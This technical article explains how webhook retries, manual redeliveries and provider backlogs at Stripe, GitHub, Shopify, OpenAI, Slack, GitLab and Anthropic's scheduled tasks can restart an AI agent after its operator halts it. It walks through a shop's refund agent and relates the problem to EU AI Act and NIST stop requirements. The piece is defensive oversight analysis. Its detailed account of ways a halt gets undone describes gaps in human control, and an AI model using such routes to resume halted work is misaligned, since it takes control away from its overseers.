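# Webhook retries and redelivery backlogs that restart a halted system

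## Why switching off a receiver does not cancel its work

A webhook is an HTTP request that one online service sends to another to report that something has happened, such as a customer paying, a programmer proposing a code change or a long computation finishing. The service that sends the request is the provider, its record of what happened is an event, and the web address it sends to is the endpoint. A webhook can start work as soon as it arrives, so a company that wants to react to payments doesn't have to check with its payment processor every minute or so for new ones. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps, do a growing share of this work.

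Webhook retries are convenient, but they can restart work that an operator meant to stop. Switching off the receiving program stops only that program. The events come from another company, which keeps its own copy of each event and decides when to deliver it. Many providers keep sending undelivered events for hours or days, so the work can begin again as soon as any program answers at the same address.

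### From the event to the worker

A hypothetical online shop accepts card payments through Stripe, a payment processor, and uses an AI agent to handle disputes and refunds. A dispute begins when a customer asks the bank to reverse a payment. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the order, and either refunds the customer or contests the claim. About 60 Stripe events an hour start the agent.

The shop first registers an endpoint with Stripe by providing a public HTTPS address and a list of the event types it needs. Stripe issues a signing secret for that endpoint. When a customer disputes a charge, Stripe creates an event and sends it to the endpoint as a POST request with a structured text body. Each request is called a delivery attempt, and one event can have many.

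The receiver is the program that answers at the endpoint. It should first check that the request is genuine, since anyone who learns the address could send a forged event. Stripe computes a signature from the secret, a timestamp and the exact body of the request, and puts the signature and timestamp in a header. The receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. By default, Stripe's libraries also reject a timestamp more than five minutes old, which guards against an attacker resending a recorded request. Stripe generates a new timestamp and signature for every delivery attempt, so this check does not filter out old events. An event from Friday that arrives on Sunday carries a signature a few seconds old.

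Next the receiver acknowledges the event by answering with a status code between 200 and 299 (a "2xx"), which the provider takes as proof of delivery. Stripe wants the answer quickly, before any complex processing. In its example, a receiver must return a 200 before it marks an invoice as paid in the accounts. So a well-built receiver just places the event in an internal queue, and a separate program, the worker, takes events from the queue and acts on them. In the shop, the worker is the refund agent. Stripe recommends the queue because a receiver that did all the work on the spot might fail under heavy load, such as at the start of a month, when many subscriptions renew together. OpenAI, in *Webhooks*, gives developers much the same advice, and counts an attempt as failed if no answer comes within a few seconds.

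An acknowledgement therefore confirms only that the event was received, not that the work was done. *Event and Webhook Delivery Semantics* (Panke, 2025), an unfinished proposal for a common standard, defines the term this way. The refund may come a second after the 200 response or, if the worker has stopped, a weekend later. Stripe's list of deliveries shows "Delivered" in both cases.

### Why providers try again

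Deliveries fail for ordinary reasons, such as a server restart, an expired certificate or a dropped network link. The usual remedy is at-least-once delivery, in which the provider stores each event before the first attempt and retries until it receives a 2xx response or its retry schedule runs out. As Svix explains in *What is at-least-once delivery?*, a provider that gets no reply in time cannot know whether the request was lost or the receiver handled it and the reply was lost. The provider resends the event in either case, which can create duplicates.

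Svix, which sells webhook software, slightly overstates the case when it attributes this guarantee to virtually every serious provider, at least if the retries have to be automatic. GitHub states in *Redelivering webhooks* that it does not automatically redeliver failed deliveries; a person or a script must request redelivery.

Providers that retry automatically normally use exponential backoff, in which the wait grows after each failure, often by doubling, so that a struggling server is not flooded with requests. Adobe makes its first retry after one minute and retries each event separately for up to 24 hours. If the first wait is one minute and each later wait doubles, the tenth retry comes about 17 hours after the first failure and the eleventh about 34 hours after it. A provider can therefore go most of a day without trying to deliver an event and then try again. The period during which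 a provider keeps retrying is called the retry window.

A handler is idempotent if receiving an event several times has the same effect as receiving it once. The common method is to log the ID of each processed event and skip any ID already in the log. This prevents the shop from refunding one customer twice, but not from issuing a refund that should not happen at all, because an event that the worker has never processed has no entry in the log. A dead-letter queue stores messages that have used up their retries, and someone can replay them later. An event that has dropped out of the retry schedule may therefore still reach a worker.

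Providers retry failed deliveries because an outage is normally an accident, and the company that suffered it wants its events back. Customers keep paying while a server is down, and a lost event can mean a paid order that nobody ships. Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints*, for example, explains how to handle undelivered events when an endpoint was "temporarily unavailable", including how to speed up recovery by working through the backlog by hand. Shopify, which runs software for online shops, wrote in *Updates to webhook retry mechanism* that its schedule should leave time for "transient errors to be resolved". The payments company ProcessOut, in *Webhook delivery and retries*, describes sending test deliveries to a failing endpoint and resuming normal traffic automatically as soon as one succeeds. These features are good engineering for an ordinary outage, and most operators would complain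 if they were missing.

### An accident and a halt look the same from outside

Suppose the shop's operator discovers on Friday at 18:00 that the agent has been issuing wrong refunds, and stops it. This is a halt, a deliberate decision that a system must stop working until someone authorises a restart. The shop plans to find the fault over the weekend and restart the agent on Sunday at 18:00. That is the planned clearance time, when an authorised person allows the system to work again. Over those 48 hours, customers keep paying and disputing payments as usual, and Stripe creates about 2,880 events for the agent, at 60 an hour.

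If the operator has switched off the receiver, delivery of each of those events fails with a refused connection or a timeout. Stripe cannot tell from either that the shutdown was deliberate. Its troubleshooting table counts failed connections, timeouts, redirects, security errors and every status code in the 400s and 500s as failed deliveries. The table's remedies are to make the server reachable, correct the address or look in the logs for the error. Each is a step towards getting the endpoint to answer again, which the shop does not want before Sunday evening. Stripe keeps retrying for up to three days, which is longer than the halt.

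One partial exception is the HTTP status code 410, which means that a resource is gone and will probably not return. The email-marketing company Mailchimp used to retry after a 410, as it did after any other error, but since the change announced in *Returning a 410 from an audience webhook will disable it* (2021), it disables the webhook instead. That is one company's rule, though, and a 410 signals permanent removal, whereas the shop means a pause. An operator can also convey the decision by disabling the endpoint in the provider's settings, but this is a separate step from switching off the server.

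After an outage, a late event is overdue work that the worker should get as soon as possible, but after a halt it is an instruction that nobody has approved. Someone still has to decide whether the agent may act at all, and then whether this refund is still right two days after the customer asked for it, since a member of staff may have paid it by hand on Saturday.

### What a stop is officially expected to achieve

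European Union law covers stopping AI systems but includes little about keeping them stopped. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The European Commission's *Article 14* gives this as the current wording, following the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026, and marks no amendment to the article.

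The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk in either sense, so this operator can use Article 14 as a standard but is probably not bound by it.

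The article does not define a safe state, set a minimum duration for the halt or mention pending work. On a narrow reading, a button that ends the agent's process would be enough, even if a retry started the agent again ten minutes later. But "safe state" seems to mean more than that, because it is hard to call a system safe when a request from another company can restart it before anyone has found the fault.

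The nearest equivalent in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Outcome Manage 2.4 in the framework's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for working mechanisms, and people who know that they are responsible, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, such as an agent that pays out wrong refunds. Govern 1.7 adds that organisations should decommission AI systems in a way that does not increase risks. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change. Like the European article, these outcomes do not mention queued events, but the emphasis on assigned responsibility is useful here because someone has to be responsible for the backlog as well as the off switch.

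### Three things the operator can stop

"Switching off the agent" can mean at least three different actions on that Friday evening, and they leave the waiting work in different places.

If the operator stops the receiver, new events pile up at Stripe as failed deliveries, but the worker keeps running and processes the events that were already in the internal queue at 18:00. If 40 events were waiting, the agent may act on all 40, including issuing wrong refunds, after the operator believes it has stopped.

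Stopping the worker ends the refunds more directly, once any action already under way has finished. The receiver keeps acknowledging events, so Stripe has nothing to retry and the events build up in the shop's own queue, where the shop can inspect them. But a manager who checks the halt on Stripe's dashboard will see every event delivered and none pending, even though the queue may hold all 2,880 by Sunday. Unless someone intervenes first, a restarted worker will begin processing them immediately.

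The third option is to revoke the worker's credentials, in this case the key the agent uses to issue refunds through Stripe. This is the strongest protection against the specific harm, because it also stops any forgotten copy of the worker from issuing refunds with the same key. But the worker keeps taking events from the queue and failing at the refund step. Depending on how it was written, it may then put the event back in the queue, move it to a dead-letter queue, or drop it as finished. Steps that do not need the key still succeed, so the agent might email customers about refunds that it cannot pay. Some receivers also use the key before they acknowledge an event. One of Stripe's sample handlers looks up the customer first and returns a 500 if the lookup fails. With a receiver like that, revoking the key causes deliveries to fail, and Stripe starts retrying them.

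| What the operator stops | What keeps running | Where events wait | What can start the work again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | The worker, until the internal queue is empty | At the provider | Any program that answers at the endpoint |
| Worker | The receiver, which keeps acknowledging | In the internal queue | Any worker that reads from the queue |
| Worker's credentials | The receiver and the worker, with failures | In the internal queue, in a dead-letter queue or at the provider, depending on the code | A new or restored key, together with a retry or replay |

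Many small companies run the receiver and the worker on one server, and an operator in a hurry will stop both by shutting that server down. If the queue is on disk, events that arrived before 18:00 on Friday and that the agent had not yet reached are still on the server, and all later events are at Stripe. When the server comes back on, both sets of events can reach the agent.

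## What Stripe, GitHub, Shopify and OpenAI do after a failed delivery

While the shop's server is off, new events wait at Stripe, and Stripe's rules determine how long they stay there and when Stripe resends them. Other providers' rules are so different that after the same weekend halt, an operator could receive all of the missed events, only those from the last few hours, or none, depending on the provider.

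The retry window limits how long a provider retries a single event. Many providers also have a separate time limit for the whole endpoint. If deliveries keep failing past that limit, the provider stops sending any events there, old or new, until the endpoint is switched on again.

### Stripe and OpenAI keep trying for three days

Stripe's three-day retry window applies only in live mode. In a sandbox, its test environment, Stripe makes only three retries over a few hours. An operator who rehearses a halt in the sandbox could therefore wrongly conclude that retries end by the next morning, when after a real halt they would continue for another two days.

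Stripe's guide doesn't give the number of attempts or the exact waits between them. But each endpoint's list of deliveries shows when Stripe will next try to deliver a pending event, so the shop's operator can check this on Saturday. The list is one of the better tools for judging whether a halted system will stay halted.

A person can also request redelivery, which Stripe calls resending. Stripe allows this for 15 days after the event from its Dashboard and for 30 days from its command-line tool. Automatic retries for Friday's events end on Monday, but a member of staff could still use the Dashboard to resend one to the agent two weeks after it occurred.

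Manually resending an event does not cancel Stripe's automatic retries, even if the receiver answers with a 2xx. If a developer resends a failed event on Saturday to check whether the server is back, and the receiver acknowledges it, Stripe still makes its next scheduled attempt, so the agent can get the same event twice. Stripe also counts missed events as undelivered when the shop fetches them through the API and handles them by hand. It keeps retrying them until the receiver answers an automatic attempt with a 200 or the retry window closes.

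According to a Stripe support article, Stripe stops delivery attempts and disables an endpoint that has been unresponsive or returning errors for "several days". Developers' blogs often claim this happens after about three days, but that figure probably comes from the retry window, since Stripe's webhook guide gives no timing for automatic disabling.

Two emails from Stripe, which users copied into WordPress support forums, suggest that the period used to be nine days. In the older one, which sappdb posted in *Problems with webhook* in about 2018, Stripe said it had disabled a test-mode endpoint after nine consecutive days of failure. The other, in the thread *Stripe Webhook Failure*, concerns a live endpoint in March 2021. Stripe had tried to reach it 529 times since 3 March and planned to stop on 12 March, nine days later. Stripe may have changed the period since then, so an operator shouldn't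 count on either three days or nine. The difference hardly matters for the shop, because its 48-hour halt will almost certainly be over before Stripe disables its endpoint.

According to the 2021 email, Stripe also relies on the endpoint when it creates subscription invoices, and may delay them for up to three days if the endpoint cannot receive the notice. If the shop sells subscriptions and uses one endpoint for everything, switching off the refund agent's receiver could also delay subscription billing.

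OpenAI also retries for up to 72 hours, with exponential backoff. Its webhooks report when long-running model work has finished, such as a batch of requests or a response generated in the background, and an agent may wait for them before starting its next step. If a job finishes just after the operator halts the agent on Friday evening, the notice can still arrive on Monday afternoon and restart the agent.

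OpenAI shows operators much less about webhook deliveries than Stripe does. In *Need more info about webhooks*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Mr.Bless complained that users could neither view a log of webhook requests nor pause and resume them. "Mark G.", apparently from OpenAI, confirmed that both features were missing. He added that webhooks apply to a whole project, so a developer cannot tie an endpoint to one API key. A later reply promised to pass on the feature requests but gave no timeline. OpenAI's current guide describes neither a log nor a way to pause, so both are probably still missing.

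Mark G. suggested logging deliveries at the receiver, using the ID in each request's header. But that log stops when the operator switches the receiver off. Nobody at the company can then see which events OpenAI is holding or when it will next send them, so staff have to work this out from their own record of unfinished jobs. Another forum user recommended putting a recording proxy in front of the endpoint. A proxy would preserve the record, but it could also replay old events, so the operator would have one more system to halt.

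### Shopify stops after four hours and may delete the subscription

Shopify's retry window is much shorter. According to Shopify's *Troubleshoot webhooks*, a receiver has five seconds to answer, and Shopify retries a failed delivery up to eight times over four hours, waiting longer after each failure. Some older pages and a summary of the forum thread *Does Shopify Re-try "Events" in case if a Middleware tool Oracle Integration* give the former figure of 19 retries.

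Shopify's webhooks may arrive more than four hours late. In the same guide, Shopify advises developers to compare an event's timestamp with the current time if receiving webhooks "up to a day late" would cause problems.

Shopify sends each retry, with the original contents, to the address that was registered when the event occurred. If an operator changes the subscription's address on Friday at 18:05, retries of earlier events will keep going to the old address, possibly until about 22:00.

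If failures persist, Shopify removes the subscription, which is the standing instruction to send a certain type of event to an endpoint. Shopify's guide does not define "persist". According to a reply to Elia_Germanetto in *Webhooks retry after an error*, apparently from a Shopify employee, Shopify deletes a subscription after eight consecutive failures if the developer created it through the Admin API (Shopify's programming interface for managing stores), but does not delete subscriptions declared in the app's configuration file. Shopify emails the app's developer before a deletion, but it sends no warning about webhooks that a merchant has set up in the store's notification settings.

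Under this rule, an operator whose system halts for a weekend could lose a subscription on the first evening, though the rule does not always take effect. In *Forcing webhook uninstall via 404 not working as expected*, Ishaan_Shettigar described trying to use it to remove about 100 merchants' subscriptions that still pointed to a retired service. The developer made the service answer every request with a 404, but after a week Shopify had removed only two or three subscriptions. Someone from Shopify replied that this was strange and referred the developer to support. Another developer suggested that a single successful delivery resets the count, which is plausible, but nobody from Shopify confirmed it in the thread.

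Shopify's guide describes no way to resend an old event. To recover from a long outage, Shopify advises developers to recreate any deleted subscriptions, fetch the data for the missing period and feed it into their webhook code. This is much like a redelivery for the worker, except that the company's own staff decide when it happens.

These rules apply to Shopify's classic webhooks. In October 2026, Shopify's *Changelog* announced that their replacement, Events, was generally available for 18 topics. Operators whose apps use Events should look up its retry rules separately.

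### GitHub does not retry at all

GitHub records a failed webhook delivery but, unlike Stripe, doesn't retry it automatically. A person or a script has to start any further attempt. According to GitHub's *Handling failed webhook deliveries*, a receiver has 30 seconds to respond to GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines. The limit on GitHub.com may be different.

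GitHub's *Viewing webhook deliveries* explains that, for three days after each delivery, users can look up what GitHub sent, when it sent it and what the receiver answered. They can also request redelivery during that time, through GitHub's website or API. Both require admin access to the repository for a repository's webhooks, or ownership of the organisation for an organisation's webhooks, so the person who runs the halted agent may not be able to do either.

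Suppose a coding agent reviews every pull request (a proposed code change), and its operator switches off the receiver at 18:00 on Friday. When the server comes back on Sunday evening, GitHub does not send the missed events. The operator can request the earliest ones until 18:00 on Monday. If an investigation delays the request until 18:00 on Tuesday, the events from the first 24 hours can no longer be redelivered.

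A GitHub App is a type of integration that acts under its own identity. GitHub does not display the app's list of recent deliveries while its webhooks are inactive. An operator who turns the webhooks off in the app's settings to strengthen the halt therefore also hides the list of what the agent has missed.

GitHub is safer than Stripe during a halt because it doesn't retry failed deliveries automatically. However, GitHub suggests that developers run a scheduled script to find failed deliveries and request them again, so a company that has followed this advice may still get automatic retries during a halt, triggered by its own script.

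### The four providers compared

| | Stripe | GitHub | Shopify | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | No connection, a timeout, or any status outside 2xx, including redirects | Server down, answer too late, or a delivery status other than "OK" | Any status outside 2xx, or an answer that comes too late | Any status outside 2xx, including redirects, or an answer that comes too late |
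| Time limit for an answer | No figure in the guide | 30 seconds on Enterprise Server | 5 seconds | "A few seconds" |
| Automatic retries | Up to 3 days in live mode; 3 retries over a few hours in a sandbox | None | Up to 8 over 4 hours | Up to 72 hours; no number given |
| Redelivery on request | 15 days (Dashboard) or 30 days (command line) | 3 days | None described; developers import the missing data | None described |
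| Automatic disabling | After "several days" of failure | None described | Removes the subscription if failures persist, with exceptions | None described |
| Effect of disabling on waiting events | Ends the retries of any event whose next attempt falls due while the endpoint is off | Does not arise | No further deliveries until the developer creates the subscription again | Not stated |

### How other providers disable endpoints

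According to Slack's *The Events API*, the workplace chat service gives a receiver three seconds to answer. If a delivery fails, Slack retries almost immediately, then after one minute, then after five. If more than 95% of delivery attempts fail within 60 minutes, Slack disables the app's event subscriptions and emails its creator and owner, who can switch them back on when ready. But Slack exempts apps that receive fewer than 1,000 events an hour. The refund agent receives 60 events an hour, so Slack would never disable its subscriptions automatically, however long the halt lasted.

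A developer can also turn on a Slack setting called Delayed Events, which adds hourly retries for 24 hours. Without it, Slack does not normally deliver an event that is more than two hours late. The operator of a halted Slack agent therefore has to check this setting to work out which events Slack might still deliver.

Slack also follows up to two redirects, whereas Stripe and OpenAI treat any redirect as a failure. If the operator redirects all traffic to a maintenance page during the halt and that page returns a 200, Slack will record the events as delivered even though no worker received them.

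GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, temporarily disables a webhook after four consecutive failures, according to its help page *Webhooks*. The webhook is disabled for one minute at first, then for longer periods of up to 24 hours, and GitLab re-enables it automatically after each period. After 40 consecutive failures, the webhook stays disabled until someone sends a test request that gets a 2xx response. Users can also resend a request manually from a log of the past two days, unless the webhook's address has changed.

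GitLab can take a long time to disable a failing webhook permanently. It does not publish how quickly the temporary disabling periods grow, but if they double each time, and the webhook fails as soon as it comes back on, they reach 24 hours after about a day and a half and the fortieth failure comes after about 26 days. When GitLab (2025) announced the current rule, it said automatic recovery would spare users from re-enabling webhooks by hand. Before that, only a few errors in the 400s could disable a webhook permanently. Companies that run GitLab on their own servers may have neither temporary nor permanent disabling, because one setting controls both.

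Smaller providers disable failing webhooks after periods ranging from 30 minutes to five days. PheedLoop, which makes conference software, disables a webhook after 30 minutes of failures (*Why was my webhook disabled?*). Factorial, which makes personnel software, makes up to 20 attempts over 48 hours, then disables the subscription (*Webhooks Policies*). Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies, sets the limit at five consecutive days in which every delivery of one event type to an address fails, and its staff contact the customer on the third day (*Persistent Failures & Disabling Logic*).

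Ironclad, a contract management software company, disables a webhook only after at least 100 consecutive failures spread over at least six days, and one success resets the count. But like Mailchimp, it disables the webhook immediately if the receiver responds with a 410.

Stedi, which handles health-insurance transactions, also disables an endpoint after 48 hours, but a manual retry can extend that period. Stedi's *Handle event deliveries and retries* lists automatic retries at 5 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours, 8 hours, 24 hours and 48 hours. A manual retry restarts the series, so if someone clicks "Retry" 40 hours into a halt, Stedi will keep trying to deliver that event for up to another 48 hours.

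### What automatic disabling means for a halt

Providers sometimes automatically disable an endpoint that has stopped responding, which ends the retries of at least some events. But this is a poor safeguard for operators, because providers designed it to save themselves from calling dead addresses.

Automatic disabling usually comes too late. Only a few of the providers with a fixed time limit would act well within the shop's 48-hour halt, and Stedi and Factorial would act around when the shop plans to restart. Disabling also depends on failed deliveries, so it will not happen if the operator has stopped only the worker.

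Disabling an endpoint at Stripe, whether automatically or by an operator's choice, also affects waiting events one at a time, as each event's next retry falls due. If the endpoint is off at that moment, Stripe stops retrying that event automatically. If someone has re-enabled the endpoint by then, the retries continue. Suppose an event's retries fall at about hours 17 and 34, as in the earlier example of doubling waits. Disabling the endpoint from hour 20 to hour 30 would not affect that event, but disabling it for ten minutes around hour 34 would end its automatic retries.

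Someone can easily re-enable a disabled webhook by accident. On GitLab, a test request that gets a 2xx response turns it back on, and a developer repairing the server over the weekend is likely to send one. If the webhook is only temporarily disabled, it comes back on without a test when the period ends. Any program answering at the endpoint by then will get the next event.

The operator can also lose events they wanted. Suppose the refund agent also took events from GitLab, and the waits doubled as above. A 24-hour disabled period would begin at about 04:00 on Sunday. If the shop restarted the agent at 18:00 that day, GitLab would send it nothing until about 04:00 on Monday unless someone ran a test. GitLab's help page describes no queue for events that occur while a webhook is off, so the operator should assume GitLab will not deliver those ten hours of events later.

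A shop can recover more easily with Stripe, because it can still list events from the past 30 days. But a search limited to failed or pending deliveries may miss events that occurred while the endpoint was disabled, since Stripe may never have tried to deliver them. If one of those events was a dispute, the shop wouldn't know to contest it.

The warning emails are another risk. Slack emails the app's creator and owner, and Stedi emails every member of the account after 2 hours of failures and again after 24. In its 2021 email, Stripe asked the recipient to try to fix the endpoint if it was important. A colleague who gets such an email on Saturday morning and doesn't know about the halt may restart the server to fix the problem. The operator should tell everyone who would get these emails about the halt on Friday evening, before the first warning arrives.

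## How a late delivery starts halted work again

Suppose a colleague who has not heard about the halt turns the shop's server back on at 11:00 on Saturday to copy some sales figures. The receiver and the worker start automatically with the server, as such programs usually do. One of the events waiting at Stripe is a dispute that a customer opened at 18:10 on Friday, ten minutes after the halt. If Stripe's waits start at one minute and double each time, as in the earlier examples, ten attempts have failed so far and the next is due at 11:13. The restart then goes like this:

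1. At 11:13 Stripe looks up the shop's hostname and sends the event again.
2. The receiver, which has been running since 11:00, accepts the connection.
3. The receiver recomputes the signature, which matches, and looks for the event's ID in the log of processed events, where there is no entry.
4. The receiver puts the event in the internal queue and returns a 200. Stripe marks the event as delivered and stops retrying it.
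5. The worker takes the event from the queue, and the agent reads the complaint and decides whether to refund the customer.

All of these programs work correctly, but none checks whether the shop has halted the agent. The agent was halted only because a server was off, so the halt ended when the colleague turned the server on. Shutting the server down again at 11:30 would not undo any refunds from that half hour or return the accepted events to Stripe. Any events the agent had not reached would still be in the queue on the server's disk.

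### Any program at the address can take the backlog

Stripe registers an endpoint as a URL, not a particular machine. For each delivery attempt, it connects to whichever machine the hostname currently points to and checks that the machine has a valid certificate. The work could therefore restart on a different server even if the operator left Friday's server unplugged all weekend.

If someone builds a replacement server from the shop's usual configuration, it has the signing secret, the refund key and a copy of the worker, so it processes late events just as the old server would have.

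Restoring the receiver from a backup can make the agent repeat work. A backup from Thursday night lacks the IDs of all the events the agent processed on Friday. Suppose the agent handled a dispute at 17:50 on Friday, but a network fault kept the acknowledgement from reaching Stripe. Stripe keeps retrying, and because the restored receiver has no record of the event's ID, the agent handles the dispute a second time.

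A test copy running under the live hostname can act on live events if its code continues after a failed signature check. Stripe issues different signing secrets for test and live mode, even when both use the same address, so a copy with only the test secret should reject live events. In the first Ruby example in Stripe's webhook guide, the receiver checks the signature only if the developer has configured a secret. If the check fails, the code prints a warning and sets the status to 400, but then handles the event anyway and returns a 200. A test copy built on that example would act on live events. With only test keys it could not refund anyone, but it might still email customers. A later Ruby example in the same guide stops as soon as the check fails.

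A stub that returns a 200 to every request doesn't restart any work, but Stripe stops retrying each backlogged event that the stub accepts. Unless the stub saved copies, the shop's staff then have to fetch the events from Stripe.

Shopify recommends that developers who move to a new address keep both endpoints active for a short period, because retries of earlier events still go to the old one. An operator who halts an app soon after such a move therefore has to find two receivers.

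### One successful delivery lifts ProcessOut's pause

At most providers, each event waits for its own next retry. ProcessOut also pauses delivery to the whole endpoint when at least half of recent attempts fail under sustained, heavy traffic. It then sends a single test delivery, called a probe, after 30 seconds. If that fails, it tries again after one minute, then after two, three, four and five, and then every seven minutes. The first 2xx response restores full delivery.

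This schedule produces more than 400 probes over a 48-hour halt. If any program at the address returns 2xx responses for even seven minutes, a probe will almost certainly reach it. Each probe is a real event from the queue, so the delivery that lifts the pause can itself start a refund.

The rest of the backlog arrives gradually because each event has its own retry timer, with waits of up to about six hours. ProcessOut randomises these waits to avoid flooding the server. A colleague who turns the server on for 15 minutes and sees only a few events could easily conclude that there was no backlog.

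ProcessOut pauses only endpoints with heavy traffic, but it does not define "heavy". The refund agent's 60 events an hour may well be too few to qualify. If so, ProcessOut would retry each event until it was 72 hours old, and successfully delivering one event would not affect the others.

### Why the usual checks accept old events

Receivers commonly check the signature, its timestamp, the sender's network address and the event's ID. A late delivery from the real provider can pass all four checks.

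Like Stripe, many providers sign every attempt afresh. OpenAI and others follow Standard Webhooks, a shared specification in which the provider signs the message ID, the time of the attempt and the body together. Svix's *What is timestamp tolerance?* explains that providers use the time of the attempt so that legitimate retries and replays pass the freshness check, however old the event is.

The creation time in the request body shows the event's age. In OpenAI's sample request, the time in the header is 60 seconds later than the creation time. If an event arrived after three days, the gap would be 72 hours, and the standard check would still pass because it uses only the header time. A developer who wants to check the creation time has to add that check.

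According to a security guide from Optimi, GitHub signs only the raw body of a webhook, not the time of the attempt, so the signature is still valid when the event is redelivered later.

Stripe also recommends accepting webhook requests only from its published network addresses. Its retries come from the same addresses, so a firewall with that rule lets them through. The log of event IDs doesn't stop events that the agent has never processed.

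Because each delivery attempt gets a fresh signature, a new signing secret applies even to events that are already waiting. If the operator changes the secret on Friday evening and expires the old one immediately, instead of having Stripe keep it valid for up to 24 hours, a forgotten copy of the receiver should reject everything Stripe sends over the weekend. This would not stop a receiver that carries on after a failed check, like the one in the Ruby example.

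### Old contents and current contents

By the time the agent acts on a late event, the contents may be days out of date. Shopify sends retries with the original data and a header, X-Shopify-Triggered-At, that gives the time of the event. Stripe's traditional "snapshot" events also contain a copy of the payment or dispute as it stood when Stripe created the event, so Stripe advises developers to fetch the latest version before acting on one.

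Stripe recommends "thin" events for new integrations. Stripe's *How events work* describes a thin event as containing little more than its type, its ID, the time and the ID of the object concerned, such as a payment. Code that needs the amount or status has to fetch the current value from Stripe. Svix argues that a thin payload forces this fetch and so makes it structurally impossible to overwrite new data with old. That claim is too strong for Stripe's thin events, because Stripe lets developers act on the type and ID alone. For example, an agent could email a customer about a new dispute without checking whether the dispute was still open.

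Fetching helps most when events arrive out of order. Stripe does not guarantee the order of delivery, and long waits between retries make mix-ups more likely. Suppose the server stays on after 11:00 on Saturday. If a customer opened a dispute at 20:00 on Friday and withdrew it at noon on Saturday, Stripe would deliver the withdrawal event straight away but might not retry the original dispute event until about 13:00. Fetching the current state would show an agent that the customer had withdrawn the dispute, which the snapshot in the late event would still show as open.

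However, the provider can return only what it has on record. If a staff member settled a complaint by bank transfer on Saturday, Stripe will still show the payment as unrefunded, and the agent may refund it again.

Thin events also add traffic when a backlog arrives. If the shop's code fetched the current state for each of the 2,880 events, it would send Stripe at least 2,880 requests. If Stripe's rate limits made some of those requests fail, a receiver that fetches before it acknowledges would return errors, and Stripe would retry those events later.

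### Claude Code tasks start on Anthropic's servers

The shop runs its own receiver, but with some AI agents, the AI company both receives the event and runs the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a feature called cloud scheduled tasks, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 as "routines". The old name still appears in the API and parts of the app.

A task is a saved prompt with selected code repositories and connected services, such as Slack. It can start on a schedule, after a GitHub event such as a new pull request, or when another program sends a request to the task's own web address. By default it runs on Anthropic's cloud servers, so shutting down every office machine would not stop it.

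Anthropic previously promised "no approval prompts during a run" in its documentation. It now writes that a new run normally starts in "auto mode", where a separate AI model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. The run stops to ask someone only in certain cases, such as after repeated blocks. Anthropic describes this as a check on individual actions and doesn't mention any check on whether the work has been halted.

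According to its current documentation, Claude Code does not reuse sessions across events, so two updates to a pull request start two independent sessions. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026), instead describes one session per pull request, which receives later updates. Operators should rely on the documentation because it is newer and more specific. Five late events about one pull request could therefore start five sessions, each of which would have to work out from the repository what the others had done.

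Anthropic limits how many GitHub events can start sessions each hour, and drops any above the limit. This caps a sudden burst, but the company may lose events it wanted.

A user can pause a task with a switch on its page. The effect depends on what starts the task:

| What starts the task | During the pause | What can start the missed work later |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | The task does not run | The next scheduled time after someone turns the task back on |
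| Request to the task's address | Anthropic returns a 400 error | A retry by the calling program |
| GitHub event | The task does not run | Not stated; Anthropic describes no queue for these events |

The main risk comes from the calling program. Suppose a monitoring tool sends an alert to a paused task, gets the 400 and keeps retrying for hours. Its next retry after the pause ends will start a session. Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API* also states that there is no idempotency key, an identifier that would let Anthropic recognise a repeated request. If a webhook caller retries a request that has already succeeded, Anthropic starts another session.

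Each task accepts up to 30 such requests an hour, and each account up to 100. Above either limit, Anthropic returns a 429 error with the time when the limit resets, so a correctly written caller will wait and try again. A backlog of 90 alerts for one task would then start 30 sessions an hour for three hours.

Disconnecting GitHub does not reliably stop a task. The task skips its runs while disconnected, but it resumes by itself if anyone reconnects GitHub within 72 hours, for any reason. After 72 hours without a connection, it turns off until someone turns it on again. Deleting the task's API token takes effect immediately, but it only blocks requests to the task's address. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can also turn off scheduled tasks for the whole organisation. The operator may need this option because each task belongs to one person's account and is not shared with colleagues.

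Claude's desktop app can also run scheduled tasks on a user's own computer. According to Anthropic, when the computer wakes or the app starts, the app checks the past seven days and makes one catch-up run for each task that missed any, discarding older missed runs. If a user closes a laptop on Friday, one run of each missed task can therefore start when they open it on Monday.

### How a finished OpenAI response continues an agent's work

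An agent that uses OpenAI's models can leave work running at OpenAI after its own server has stopped. In OpenAI's background mode, a developer submits a request and collects the response later, and the model keeps running even if the connection drops. Suppose the refund agent submitted a dispute at 17:58 on Friday, two minutes before the halt, and the model finished at 18:04. OpenAI would send a "response.completed" event to the switched-off server and keep retrying the delivery.

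The event contains only the response's ID. In OpenAI's sample code, the handler fetches the response and prints the text, which is harmless. In a working agent, the response might be a request to issue a refund. The handler would issue it and send the result back to the model for the next step. If that step also ran in the background, it would end with another event, which would trigger the handler again. One late delivery can restart a whole chain of work, so even a small backlog can be dangerous.

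An operator who has a response's ID can cancel it through the API, but only while the model is still running. Under some data-retention settings, OpenAI deletes background responses after about ten minutes, so a webhook delivered after that would give the handler the ID of a deleted response. With OpenAI's Python example, the failed fetch would cause an error, which would trigger more retries. A handler that resubmitted the job whenever its result was missing would start new work.

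OpenAI's newer Agents API keeps an ongoing session for each agent and reports changes in the session's state. OpenAI's *Session webhooks* lists one event for a session that is idle and ready for more input, and another for a session that needs something, such as the result of a function run by the company's own code. If the shop's code responds to an idle event by giving the agent the next dispute on its list, one idle event from Friday that arrives late is enough to restart the agent.

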